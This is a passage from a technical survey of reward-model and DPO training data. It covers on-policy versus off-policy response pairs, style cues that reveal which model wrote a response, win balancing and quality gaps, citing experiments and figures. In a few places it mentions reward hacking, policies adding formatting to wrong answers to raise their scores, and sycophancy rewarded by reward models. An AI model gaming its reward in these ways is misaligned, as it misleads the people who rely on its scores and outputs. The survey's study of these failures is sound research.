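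Both responses in a pair always came from the same generator, so the reward model could not succeed by learning to recognize Gemini's style. It also meant that no pair compared a Gemini answer with a Qwen answer. For each prompt, the combined set had one comparison between two weak answers and one between two strong answers, so the labels did not establish that the strong answers were better than the weak ones. This is the disconnected case from the previous section, with four responses and two comparisons.

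Answers from Gemini made poor training data for a reward model, but they worked reasonably well as text to imitate and as a source of explicit grading criteria. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy directly on Gemini answers, again with two per prompt, it reached a win rate of 25.8% and a HealthBench score of about 0.30, better than the policy trained against the Gemini reward model. They also had GPT-4.1 write a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, for each prompt, and had a smaller model grade responses by it. Revising each rubric using one pair of Gemini answers raised the resulting policy's win rate from 21.7% to 26.5% and its HealthBench score from 0.3004 to 0.3163.

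The experiment's result applies mainly to a developer with little data, such as 5,000 prompts in a specialized field. It does not show that off-policy pairs fail at every scale. Zhang and colleagues point out that others have trained good reward models on off-policy data, with up to 20 million samples. Skywork-Reward-V2 is the obvious example.

### Accurate on other models' responses

*Chasing the Tail* measured its reward models only through the policies they produced. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, also measured the reward models directly. They needed a known true reward, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and relabelled the UltraFeedback dataset with it. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small and fairly weak language model, after supervised fine-tuning.

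Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts. In the first training set, every prompt came with a pair of responses sampled from the policy. In the others, a growing share of the prompts kept their original UltraFeedback pairs, written by other models. The researchers then tested all five reward models on held-out prompts, once with pairs from the policy and once with UltraFeedback pairs.

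| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The reward model in the last row would look like the best of the five on a benchmark built from other models' responses, but it is the worst at ranking the policy's own responses, with accuracy less than nine points above chance. When Razin and colleagues trained the policy with reward models of this kind, accurate off-policy and inaccurate on-policy, the policy learned poorly. Training also tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The results were similar when they used a smaller policy, a different fine-tuning set, or another reward model to define the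 true reward.

Low on-policy accuracy may not be the whole cause, because the last column falls as well. Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model places the policy's own responses to a prompt:

variance = ½ · average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )², with y and y′ sampled independently from the policy.

Razin and colleagues prove that, whatever the reward model's accuracy, the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound that scales as the variance to the power −1/3. Halving the variance, roughly the change from the first row to the last, therefore raises that bound by about 26%. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together, with a variance of 0.111. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models.

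The formula suggests why on-policy pairs raise the variance. It averages squared score differences between two samples from the policy, and the Bradley–Terry loss widens those same differences when the training pairs are on-policy. A reward model trained on other models' responses learns to separate those responses, using features that may hardly differ among the policy's own samples. The experiment therefore supports using on-policy pairs, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from better ranking and how much from wider spacing between scores.

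Widely spaced scores don't make up for inaccurate ranking, though. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The reward model that spread its scores most widely produced the largest increase in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not increase correspondingly. The best of the four reward models also varied by policy.

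The second row of the table may be the most useful. Replacing a quarter of the on-policy pairs with outside ones lowered on-policy accuracy by 0.4 points and raised off-policy accuracy by 10.2. Going from half on-policy pairs to none raised off-policy accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered on-policy accuracy by 5.3. A mixture gets nearly all the benefit of each kind of pair, at least for this small policy and with noiseless labels from a reward model.

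A later study complicates the argument for relevance to the policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that wrong scores on responses the policy is very unlikely to write have a negligible effect on training. If this holds more generally, a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to probable responses should better predict which reward model will train the best policy. They tested this with 13 reward models and four policies of one to three billion parameters, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Weighting each pair of responses by their probability under the policy did not consistently improve the predictions. Every version of accuracy they tried had a correlation below 0.4 with the policies' improvement, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

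This is evidence against the simple account that reward models underperform mainly because their test pairs are off-policy. It's weaker evidence against training on on-policy pairs. Reweighting a fixed set can emphasize the responses closest to the policy's own, but it can't add responses that the policy would write. Shang and colleagues also changed how they measured existing reward models, not what the models trained on.

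### Results from DPO

More experiments have compared the two kinds of pairs under DPO, so their results concern policies only.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. For each prompt, the researchers collected four responses from this policy and four from other open models, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score them from 0 to 9. They then formed four pairs per prompt, keeping the distribution of score gaps the same in every condition. The best arrangement paired one policy response with each of the four external responses. Averaged over six benchmarks, it beat pairs of external responses by 1.38 points and pairs of the policy's own responses by 2.56, so using only external responses was slightly better than using only the policy's own.

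Mixing helped less in a more carefully selected dataset. When He and colleagues applied mixing to pairs they had already chosen for high scores and moderate gaps, the average rose by only 0.65 points. The benefit also depended on each source supplying both preferred and rejected responses.

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) used the same policy as well as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and drew responses from the policy and from an existing dataset with equal probability. Neither source alone was clearly better overall, but the gap between them depended on the task. With the Llama policy, on-policy pairs led by 5.72 points on maths prompts and 7.02 on coding, and trailed by 2.85 on creative writing and 3.29 on personal recommendations. Each figure is based on only some of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, so the samples are small. The lead on maths and coding is more convincing than the deficit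 on the other two tasks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, studied when the benefit of using a stronger model's responses outweighs their unfamiliarity to the policy. For every prompt, they sampled five responses from one generator, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. They first trained a version of Mistral 7B that had learned from example answers but had little other post-training. Pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far larger model, produced a clearly better policy than Mistral's own pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had full post-training, the policy's own pairs gave better results, by 1.2 and 2.6 points respectively.

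In their remedy, the stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response, and the policy writes the rest. With Gemma as the policy and Qwen as the stronger model, this closed most of the gap in average ArmoRM score between their responses. On a measure of how natural a response is for the policy, these continuations scored 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Gemma's own responses and 0.54 for Qwen's. A few opening words can apparently lead a model to write a better answer in its own style.

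The table compares the last two studies' results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a policy's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's own, with a correction for length. All the training prompts came from UltraFeedback.

| Experiment | Policy | On-policy | Off-policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Khashabi | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.9 | 29.4 |
| Li and Khashabi | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 15.2 | 14.2 | 20.6 |
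| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.1 | 46.9 | 50.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | 68.4 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B-it | 50.4 | 50.7 | 56.1 |

Combining the sources gave the best results every time, and the two sources performed similarly when used alone. The last three figures in the right-hand column may somewhat overstate the advantage of Wang and colleagues' method, since they searched for good training settings and prefix lengths for it but took the settings for on-policy DPO from earlier work.

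Which outside model wrote the responses mattered more than whether the pairs were on-policy or off-policy. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen's responses with those of Athene-70B, another large open model, the Gemma 9B policy's win rate fell from 65.8% to 57.2%. An average over off-policy responses is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular generator.

### Why the results differ

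The results conflict most for weak policies. Training on a stronger model's pairs helped the lightly trained Mistral under DPO, but it produced a worse reward model for Qwen3-8B-Base. These experiments differ in subject, labeller and models, so several explanations are possible. The most plausible is that DPO, unlike reward model training, also teaches the policy to imitate the preferred responses.

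Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that when the preferred responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO approximates ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, provided that β, the constant in DPO's implicit score, is small. In their experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. On prompts from a second dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. Fine-tuning therefore achieved nearly all the improvement without rejected responses, and so without comparisons.

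A reward model learns from an excellent response only through how it differs from the response it is compared with. This fits *Chasing the Tail*, where imitating Gemini's answers worked better than learning from comparisons between them. A cleaner test would train a DPO policy and a reward model on the same on-policy and off-policy sets and check whether the set that works better for one works worse for the other.

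The same distinction may explain why instruction-tuned policies gained less from outside pairs. Such a model already writes good answers, so it has less to gain from imitation, but learning from unfamiliar text still has the same drawbacks. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen's responses were only slightly better than the 9B Gemma's own, with average ArmoRM scores of 0.151 and 0.147.

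The effect of task type needs a different explanation. On a maths problem, a policy's own samples often include both a right and a wrong answer, and comparing them exposes an error the policy actually makes. When the task is to write a story, its samples are more likely to resemble one another. Li and Khashabi note that samples from a single model often share the same opening, whereas UltraFeedback draws on multiple models. If this explanation is right, it should also apply to reward models, since it concerns what can be learned from a comparison, but the evidence comes only from policies.

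Mixing on-policy and outside responses helps with both weaknesses, but the experiments don't agree on a ratio. Li and Khashabi got the best results with equal shares. Pan and colleagues found that when the preferred responses were good, adding 10% on-policy data as rejected responses raised the AlpacaEval result from 34.5% to 39.4%. Doubling the share to 20% gave no further gain. When the preferred responses were mediocre, the same 10% raised the result only from 25.8% to 27.7%, still below what good responses achieved without on-policy data.

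For a reward model, the figures from Razin and colleagues are the better guide because they measure ranking directly. They support making at least half of the pairs on-policy and drawing the rest from outside sources. Developers who do this should also include some pairs that compare the policy's responses with outside ones, which the reward model experiment in *Chasing the Tail* lacked. The outside response should not win all of these comparisons.

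### A policy that keeps changing

Even on-policy pairs become less relevant during training, as the policy moves away from its first samples. This drift also limits the proof by Shang and colleagues that errors on improbable responses are harmless. The proof requires the wrongly scored responses to have a very small initial probability, and the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so errors that are harmless in a short run may do a lot of harm if training continues.

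The traditional approach is to collect new comparisons as the policy improves, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators compared responses from variants of the current chat model in weekly batches, eventually producing more than 1.4 million pairs. Meta gathered comparisons on the latest versions before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of responses that are missing from its training data. It also kept older public preference datasets in the training mixture because it found no sign that they did harm.

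## What goes wrong when preferred and rejected responses come from different models?

Combining a policy's own responses with those of other models is risky when one source wins most of the comparisons, because models differ in more than quality. One may open with a compliment, number its points and close with an offer of further help, while another writes short, plain paragraphs. If the first supplies most of the chosen responses, a reward model can lower its training loss by scoring compliments, numbering and offers of help higher. These features are provenance cues, meaning that they reveal which model wrote a response and predict the label but have no bearing on quality. Scores that depend on them become unreliable when a new model writes in a different style, or when a policy adopts the style without the quality.

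### A phrase that predicts the winner

Suppose a phrase has no bearing on quality but appears in 60% of model A's responses and 10% of model B's. Each training pair compares a response from A with one from B. In 42% of pairs, both responses contain the phrase or neither does, so these pairs give no information about it. In 54% of pairs (0.6 × 0.9), only A's response contains it, and in 4% (0.1 × 0.4), only B's does.

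If A always wins, the response with the phrase is chosen in 54 of every 58 informative pairs. A reward model whose only input is the phrase therefore learns to prefer the response containing it with probability 0.93. If A wins 70% of pairs, regardless of where the phrase appears, the response with the phrase is chosen in 39 of the 58 (0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 4), and the probability falls to 0.67.

| Share of pairs that A wins | Probability of preferring the response with the phrase | Score bonus for the phrase |
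|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.93 | 2.60 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

The density-ratio formula gives the same bonus of 2.60 when chosen and rejected responses come from two separate sources. Correctness may add much less to the reward. Suppose A answers correctly 80% of the time and B 60%, and neither model uses the phrase more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. If A's response is always chosen, a correct answer gets a bonus of log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.2/0.4) = 0.98. A wrong answer with the phrase then outscores a correct one without it by 1.62. More pairs from A and B would not change this. Small cues also add up. A habit found in 55% of A's responses and 45% of B's adds only 0.40, but ten such independent habits add 4.0.

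How much the phrase matters also depends on where the labels come from. If a judge picks the better response in each pair and the reward model can detect quality as well as the judge can, the phrase adds nothing to the reward model's predictions and gets no bonus, even if A wins 70% of pairs. The phrase gets a bonus only to the extent that it stands in for quality the reward model fails to detect. But if the developer marks A's response as chosen whatever its content, the generator's identity predicts the label perfectly.

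*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) illustrates the same failure with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them. When most of the chosen responses in the training data are sycophantic, the reward model misranks test pairs in which the better response isn't sycophantic.

### Setting a larger model against a smaller one

Some developers label pairs by which model wrote each response, because this removes the need for a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Scott Geng and colleagues argue that a policy can learn from two mediocre responses as long as the chosen one is better. They take two models from the same family and mark the larger model's response as chosen. They built 21 datasets this way, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that model size was a good proxy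 for GPT-4o's judgements. Ai2 has since used the method for Olmo 3.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied how much such pairs reveal about their generators. They prove that if the same generator always wins, any single feature predicts the label with accuracy

accuracy = ½ + ½ · | p_A − p_B |,

where p_A and p_B are the shares of each model's responses that have the feature, and pairs in which it doesn't separate the responses count as coin flips. For the phrase above, the accuracy is 75%.

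A dataset-wide average can hide a cue that distinguishes preferred from rejected responses within each subject. Suppose model A writes the preferred responses and model B the rejected ones. A uses a formatting marker in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, while B does the opposite. The marker predicts the label with 80% accuracy within each subject, but has no predictive value across a dataset split evenly between the two. A reward model can still use the marker because it can identify the subject from the prompt.

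Curci and colleagues then took the preference mixture for OLMo 2 1B, a small Ai2 model, and regenerated the responses using several pairs of larger and smaller models. A response's length often indicated whether it came from the larger model, but not in every model family.

| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
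|---|---|---|
| Original mixture: many models, AI judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

Formatting strongly distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones even where length did not. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart in answers to grade-school maths problems, using features such as bold text and hash marks but not length. They tested one OLMo 2 pairing and another pairing picked to show how extreme the problem can be. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pairing and 100% for the other.

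The evidence that this does harm comes only from DPO policies. The original mixture raised OLMo 2 1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet in a wider set of training runs, policies learned to rank the single-pair training data about 27% more accurately than the original mixture. This is what one would expect if the policies were learning cues.

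This doesn't prove that cues caused the damage. The original mixture had different generators as well as a judge, and Curci and colleagues didn't remove the cues directly to see whether performance recovered. A reward model trained with the same loss on the same pairs could lower its loss in the same way, but these experiments don't measure how much it would do so.

### Surface patterns in a benchmark

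Telltale patterns also occur in test data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built a system that searches labelled text for them. GPT-4o looks at examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a test a computer can run. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

They searched the preference data in RewardBench 2, which is a benchmark, not a training set. The table lists some of the patterns they found. An odds ratio of 6.4 on the rejected side means that the odds of being a rejected response are 6.4 times as high with the pattern as without it.

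| Domain | Pattern | Side | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | The phrase "In summary," | Rejected | 4.9 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

In the domain for precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

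Not all of these patterns are provenance cues. In the safety domain, the correct response usually declines the request, and apologies are a normal part of declining. The stock opening in Math looks more like a provenance cue, perhaps a habit of one of the benchmark's 20 models that happened to be right more often. The patterns also differ in direction between domains, so a reward model that simply favours long, heavily formatted answers would score higher in Factuality and lower in Focus.

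Some associations are weaker than they appear from their odds ratios. In Focus, 82% of responses longer than 300 words are rejected, but the rate across all responses is already 75%, because each prompt has three rejected responses and one chosen response.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not check whether any reward model uses these patterns. In their experiments with two ordinary text classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, editing out a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either. So developers can use a search like this to choose which patterns to test, but they have to run the test on the reward model.

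### How much style costs a reward model

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object to benchmarks that take the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, because a reward model can pass by recognizing the strong model's style. In their own benchmark, *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote both responses for about four fifths of the prompts. The main exception is harmful requests, for which an uncensored model wrote the dangerous answers.

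For chat prompts, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and human annotators then verified them. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong. GPT-4o also produced three versions of each response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting.

Every version of the correct response is compared with every version of the incorrect one. In the easy condition the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition, a reward model called URM gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" 4.47. It gave a longer version of the incorrect sentence 4.66.

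Liu and colleagues report these results for Skywork's own reward models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The older model's accuracy drops 46.8 points from easy to hard pairs and falls below chance, so when style and correctness conflict, it scores the wrong response higher more often than not. The newer Llama model drops only 10.5 points, although it has less than a third as many parameters. Better training data probably explains much of the difference. But the Qwen3 model in the middle row, trained on the same collection as the Llama model, scores 16 points lower on hard pairs, so the base model matters too.

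Hard accuracy can also vary a lot between similar training sets. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists the first version of the 27B model at 54.9 on hard pairs, nearly 13 points above the second. Between the two versions, Skywork removed about 5,000 of some 80,000 training pairs, though other training details may also have changed.

RM-Bench measures the total effect of length and formatting on a reward model, but not how much of that effect comes from pairing responses from different generators. Provenance cues are one possible source, and judges who favour long answers are another.

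This reliance on style seems to carry over to policies. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and the policies trained against them with PPO. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat produced policies whose results depended less on style. Across maths, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench accuracy correlated with policy performance at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. This evidence is not conclusive because it comes from only four reward models.

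### One generator, or balanced wins

The simplest remedy is to sample both responses from the same model. The phrase is then equally likely to appear in either response, and the label can't depend on which model wrote it. A judge who likes the phrase can still reintroduce the bias.

But if both responses in every pair come from the same model, as in *Chasing the Tail*, no label compares strong responses with weak ones, so a developer also needs some pairs whose responses come from different models.

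For those pairs, the developer can balance the wins. If A wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons with B, they can keep all 300 of B's wins and a random 300 of A's. This discards 400 pairs, but the phrase no longer predicts which response won, and every remaining label is still the judge's own. Giving each of A's wins a weight of 3/7 in the loss also balances the wins, without discarding any pairs. When A wins 95% of the time, though, discarding leaves only 100 of the 1,000 pairs, and reweighting would make the result depend heavily on B's 50 wins. The developer also has to balance the wins within each subject, or the reward model can learn separate cues for maths and code.

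AIR's finding that each source should supply both preferred and rejected responses supports the same conclusion, but it comes from DPO experiments that did not test exact balance.

Adding more generators is a weaker version of the same idea. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance, drew each response pair from two different tiers, and marked the higher-tier response as chosen. Compared with single pairs of models, this raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one DPO policy, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third. A fourth policy showed no improvement. The benefit may have been limited because top-tier responses were still always chosen and bottom-tier responses always rejected, so any trait shared within a tier still predicted the label.

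### Adding pairs that separate quality from style

Developers can also create new pairs to counteract the cues. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify the qualities that matter in a good answer, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite UltraFeedback responses so that one quality was better or worse. They labeled improved versions as preferred over the originals, and the originals as preferred over worsened versions. Gemini's writing therefore appears among both chosen and rejected responses, which limits how much the reward model can learn to favor Gemini's style if the two kinds of pair are about equally common.

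Like other edited pairs, these do not guarantee that scores are comparable across pairs. The researchers also added ties. They might take two answers about why the sky is blue and attach them to a question about baking bread. Neither answers the new question, so neither should score higher. With d as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ].

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal. If a stock phrase raises one answer's score 2.60 above the other's, the loss is 1.37, and training reduces that bonus even if the developer doesn't know which phrase is responsible.

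The table shows average accuracy on the first RewardBench for models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses written for other prompts.

| Base model | Original pairs only | RRM | Edited pairs and ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

With Gemma-2-9B, the new method raised accuracy on safety from 69.3% to 84.1%, but it scored 65.8% on difficult chat pairs, below RRM's 69.2%.

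The method also improved best-of-N sampling. With four candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the new reward model's selection in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, there were fewer ties, and GPT-4 still preferred the new model's selection about twice as often (45% to 22%).

Srivastava and colleagues also tested ties between a response and its paraphrase, a direct way to teach a reward model to ignore wording. These helped, but ties that used an irrelevant question gave the best RewardBench results. On reWordBench, which rewords test items or adds clutter without changing their meaning, the best approach was to rewrite the rejected response to match the chosen one's content and label the two a tie. Paraphrasing may also change a response's content, which would make the tie label wrong.

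*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) instead searches for responses that the current reward model scores wrongly and adds them to the training set with the correct label.

### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

DynaCF uses rewritten responses without adding them to the training set. For each chosen response, simple rules produce versions with plainer formatting, wording or tone. During training, the method measures how much the gap between the chosen and rejected scores changes when a plainer version replaces the original. The pair's weight in the loss is

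weight = max( 0.1, 1 − s ),

where s is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty for each plainer version that falls below the rejected response. If the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.9, s is 0.6 and the pair counts for 0.4.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, a large gain that only brought it to chance. Qwen3-8B's rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on easy pairs barely changed.

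The timing of the measurement mattered. When the weights were computed once, before training, hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, below the 41.3% of ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which cues predict the labels, so the changes in its scores after a rewrite poorly predict which pairs will cause trouble later. Filtering a dataset once for suspicious style could fail for the same reason.

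Changing the training dataset appears to have a larger effect than reweighting. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B score 67.9% and 70.1% on hard pairs without weighting for style. The comparison is rough because the two projects differ in dataset size and much else.

### When a stronger model's style is informative

Some features that distinguish a strong model's responses may deserve reward. A worked solution is easier to check than a bare answer, and headings can help a reader through a long explanation. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that adding generators will not make length uninformative if better models generally write longer answers. They distinguish this general tendency from a quirk that happens to separate two particular models. Geng and colleagues' gains from size-based labels also suggest that such pairs contain a real quality signal along with the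 cues.

The strength of that signal depends on the task. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with known correct answers for seven pairings of a larger and a smaller model. The larger model was right more often in every pairing, by about 14 to 16 percentage points on search tasks and 6 to 8 on reasoning. But only 18% to 24% of the response pairs had exactly one correct answer. Among those, the size-based label was correct for 85% to 89% of search pairs and about 66% of reasoning pairs. In most of the remaining pairs, both answers were wrong, so correctness does not support the label.

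*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the difference in ability between two generators from the difference in quality between two particular responses. A label based on model size records only the difference between generators. Style can track that difference well without reliably indicating which of two responses is better.

Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because a policy can add headings to a wrong answer more easily than it can correct it. Style and quality can therefore stop being correlated in the responses the reward model scores, even if they were correlated across the generators in the dataset.

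Pairs written by a single generator can help show whether a feature does more than indicate which model wrote a response. If a model's longer answers tend to beat its own shorter answers to the same prompts, length may be a sign of quality, or the judge may simply prefer longer answers. Checking correctness separately can distinguish these explanations on prompts with known answers. If length predicts the winner only when the generators differ, the reward model should not learn to rely on it.

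## How varied should the responses be, and how far apart in quality?

A developer can vary the responses by drawing them from more generators or by changing the quality gap between the two responses in each pair. Pairing a strong model with a weak one tends to change both, but a developer can change either one separately. Nine models of similar ability write in many styles with little difference in quality, while a single model that solves a maths problem on half its attempts supplies both right and wrong answers.

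### More generators, same number of pairs

Adding generators should weaken the cues that reveal which model wrote a response. Curci and colleagues prove that when a dataset mixes many pairings of models, a feature predicts the label only to the extent that its frequency differs between chosen and rejected responses, averaged across the pairings. Suppose bullet points are 50 percentage points more common in the chosen response for one pairing, 10 points more common for a second, and 30 points less common for a third. In the first pairing alone, bullet points predict the label with 75% accuracy. In an equal mixture of the three, the average difference is 10 points and the accuracy falls to 55%.

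When the number of response pairs is fixed, using more generators leaves fewer comparisons between any two of them. Nine generators form 36 pairings, so a set of 36,000 response pairs has about 1,000 for each pairing. Whether that hurts depends on how well what the reward model learns from one pairing generalizes to the others.

A direct test would train reward models on responses from two, four and eight generators, keeping the prompts, labeller and number of pairs the same, and then evaluate them on responses from new models. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Bradley–Terry reward models, but two experiments come close.

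The first is Curci and colleagues' comparison of nine generators with single pairs of models, which measured only DPO policies. Every run used the same prompts and 1,000 training steps of 128 pairs. Much of the gain came from one test of instruction following, IFEval, on which Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.11 points with nine generators and lost 0.05 with single pairs. With nine generators, its average over all the tests rose by only 0.54, so its other scores must have fallen on average. The labelling rule also changed, from model size to scores on IFEval and two other tests, which may explain some of the gain on IFEval.

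The second comes from the rubric experiments in *Chasing the Tail*, where a language model grades responses against written criteria. Zhang and colleagues refined each rubric with four pairs of strong responses from either Gemini 2.5 Pro or a wider pool of strong models. The wider pool raised the trained policy's win rate on medical prompts from 31.4% to 34.4%, but the gains on three other prompt sets were one percentage point or less. The rubrics' accuracy in ranking responses hardly changed. A rubric is also less exposed to a generator's style than a reward model that learns from whole responses, so the benefit for a reward model could be quite different.

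### Reliable labels or fine distinctions

Judges are less consistent when the two responses in a pair are close in quality. They will almost always prefer a correct explanation of why the sky is blue to the claim that it reflects the ocean, but their choice between two correct explanations, one slightly clearer than the other, is close to random. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) treats this inconsistency as expected noise that averages out over many comparisons. That works for ranking a few language models that are compared thousands of times. But a response in preference data often appears in only one comparison, so errors average out only if the reward model can learn from similar responses in other pairs.

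Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculate how the gap in quality between two responses affects the accuracy of the labels. In their model, a labeller picks the better response with probability σ(skill × gap), and the quality of one model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. If skill times the standard deviation of quality is 1, 67.5% of the labels are correct, and if it is about 3.2, 84.3% are correct. Tripling the spread in quality improves the labels as much as tripling the labeller's skill.

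But an easy label may teach little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about refusals or format and nothing subtle about truthfulness. A formula in *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a study of which comparisons are most worth labelling, shows both sides of the trade-off. For a reward that depends on one feature, the information in a comparison about that feature's weight is

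information = d² · p · (1 − p),

where d is the difference in the feature between the two responses and p is the probability that the better one wins. If the true weight is 1, d is also the quality gap.

| Quality gap | Better response wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

A comparison is most informative when the quality gap between the two responses is about 2.4, where the labeller picks the worse one once in twelve times. At narrower gaps the label is noisier, and at wider gaps it is too predictable to add much information. Very wide gaps have another drawback, because real responses differ in many features at once. If the rejected response is wrong, rude and off topic, the label doesn't show which fault mattered.

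Sun and colleagues also tested directly how the quality gap between paired responses affects reward models. They sampled ten responses per prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. The same model, with noise added, stood in for the human labeller. One training set paired the two middle-ranked responses, and the other paired the best with the worst. The new reward models were small networks on top of fixed text embeddings, and they were judged by best-of-N sampling. The models trained on middle-ranked pairs often failed to pick better responses at all, while those trained on best-and-worst pairs did better.

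This result favours pairs with a wide quality gap, but mostly because labellers make fewer mistakes on them. If quality is normally distributed and the labeller's skill times the standard deviation of quality is 1, the labeller gets about 56% of the middle pairs right and about 94% of the extreme ones. The experiment doesn't show which pairs would train a better reward model if a more accurate judge labelled both sets.

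Ordinary sampling seems to produce the less useful kind of pair. Sun and colleagues found that two random responses from one model were, on average, about as close in score as the middle-ranked pairs. Finding the highest- and lowest-scoring responses requires already having a reward model. They instead compared responses to different prompts, which widened the average gap in score and helped most where responses to the same prompt were alike. However, their labels came from a reward model, which can score a poem and a tax answer on the same scale, and people may find that comparison much harder.

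### When rejected responses are very easy or very hard

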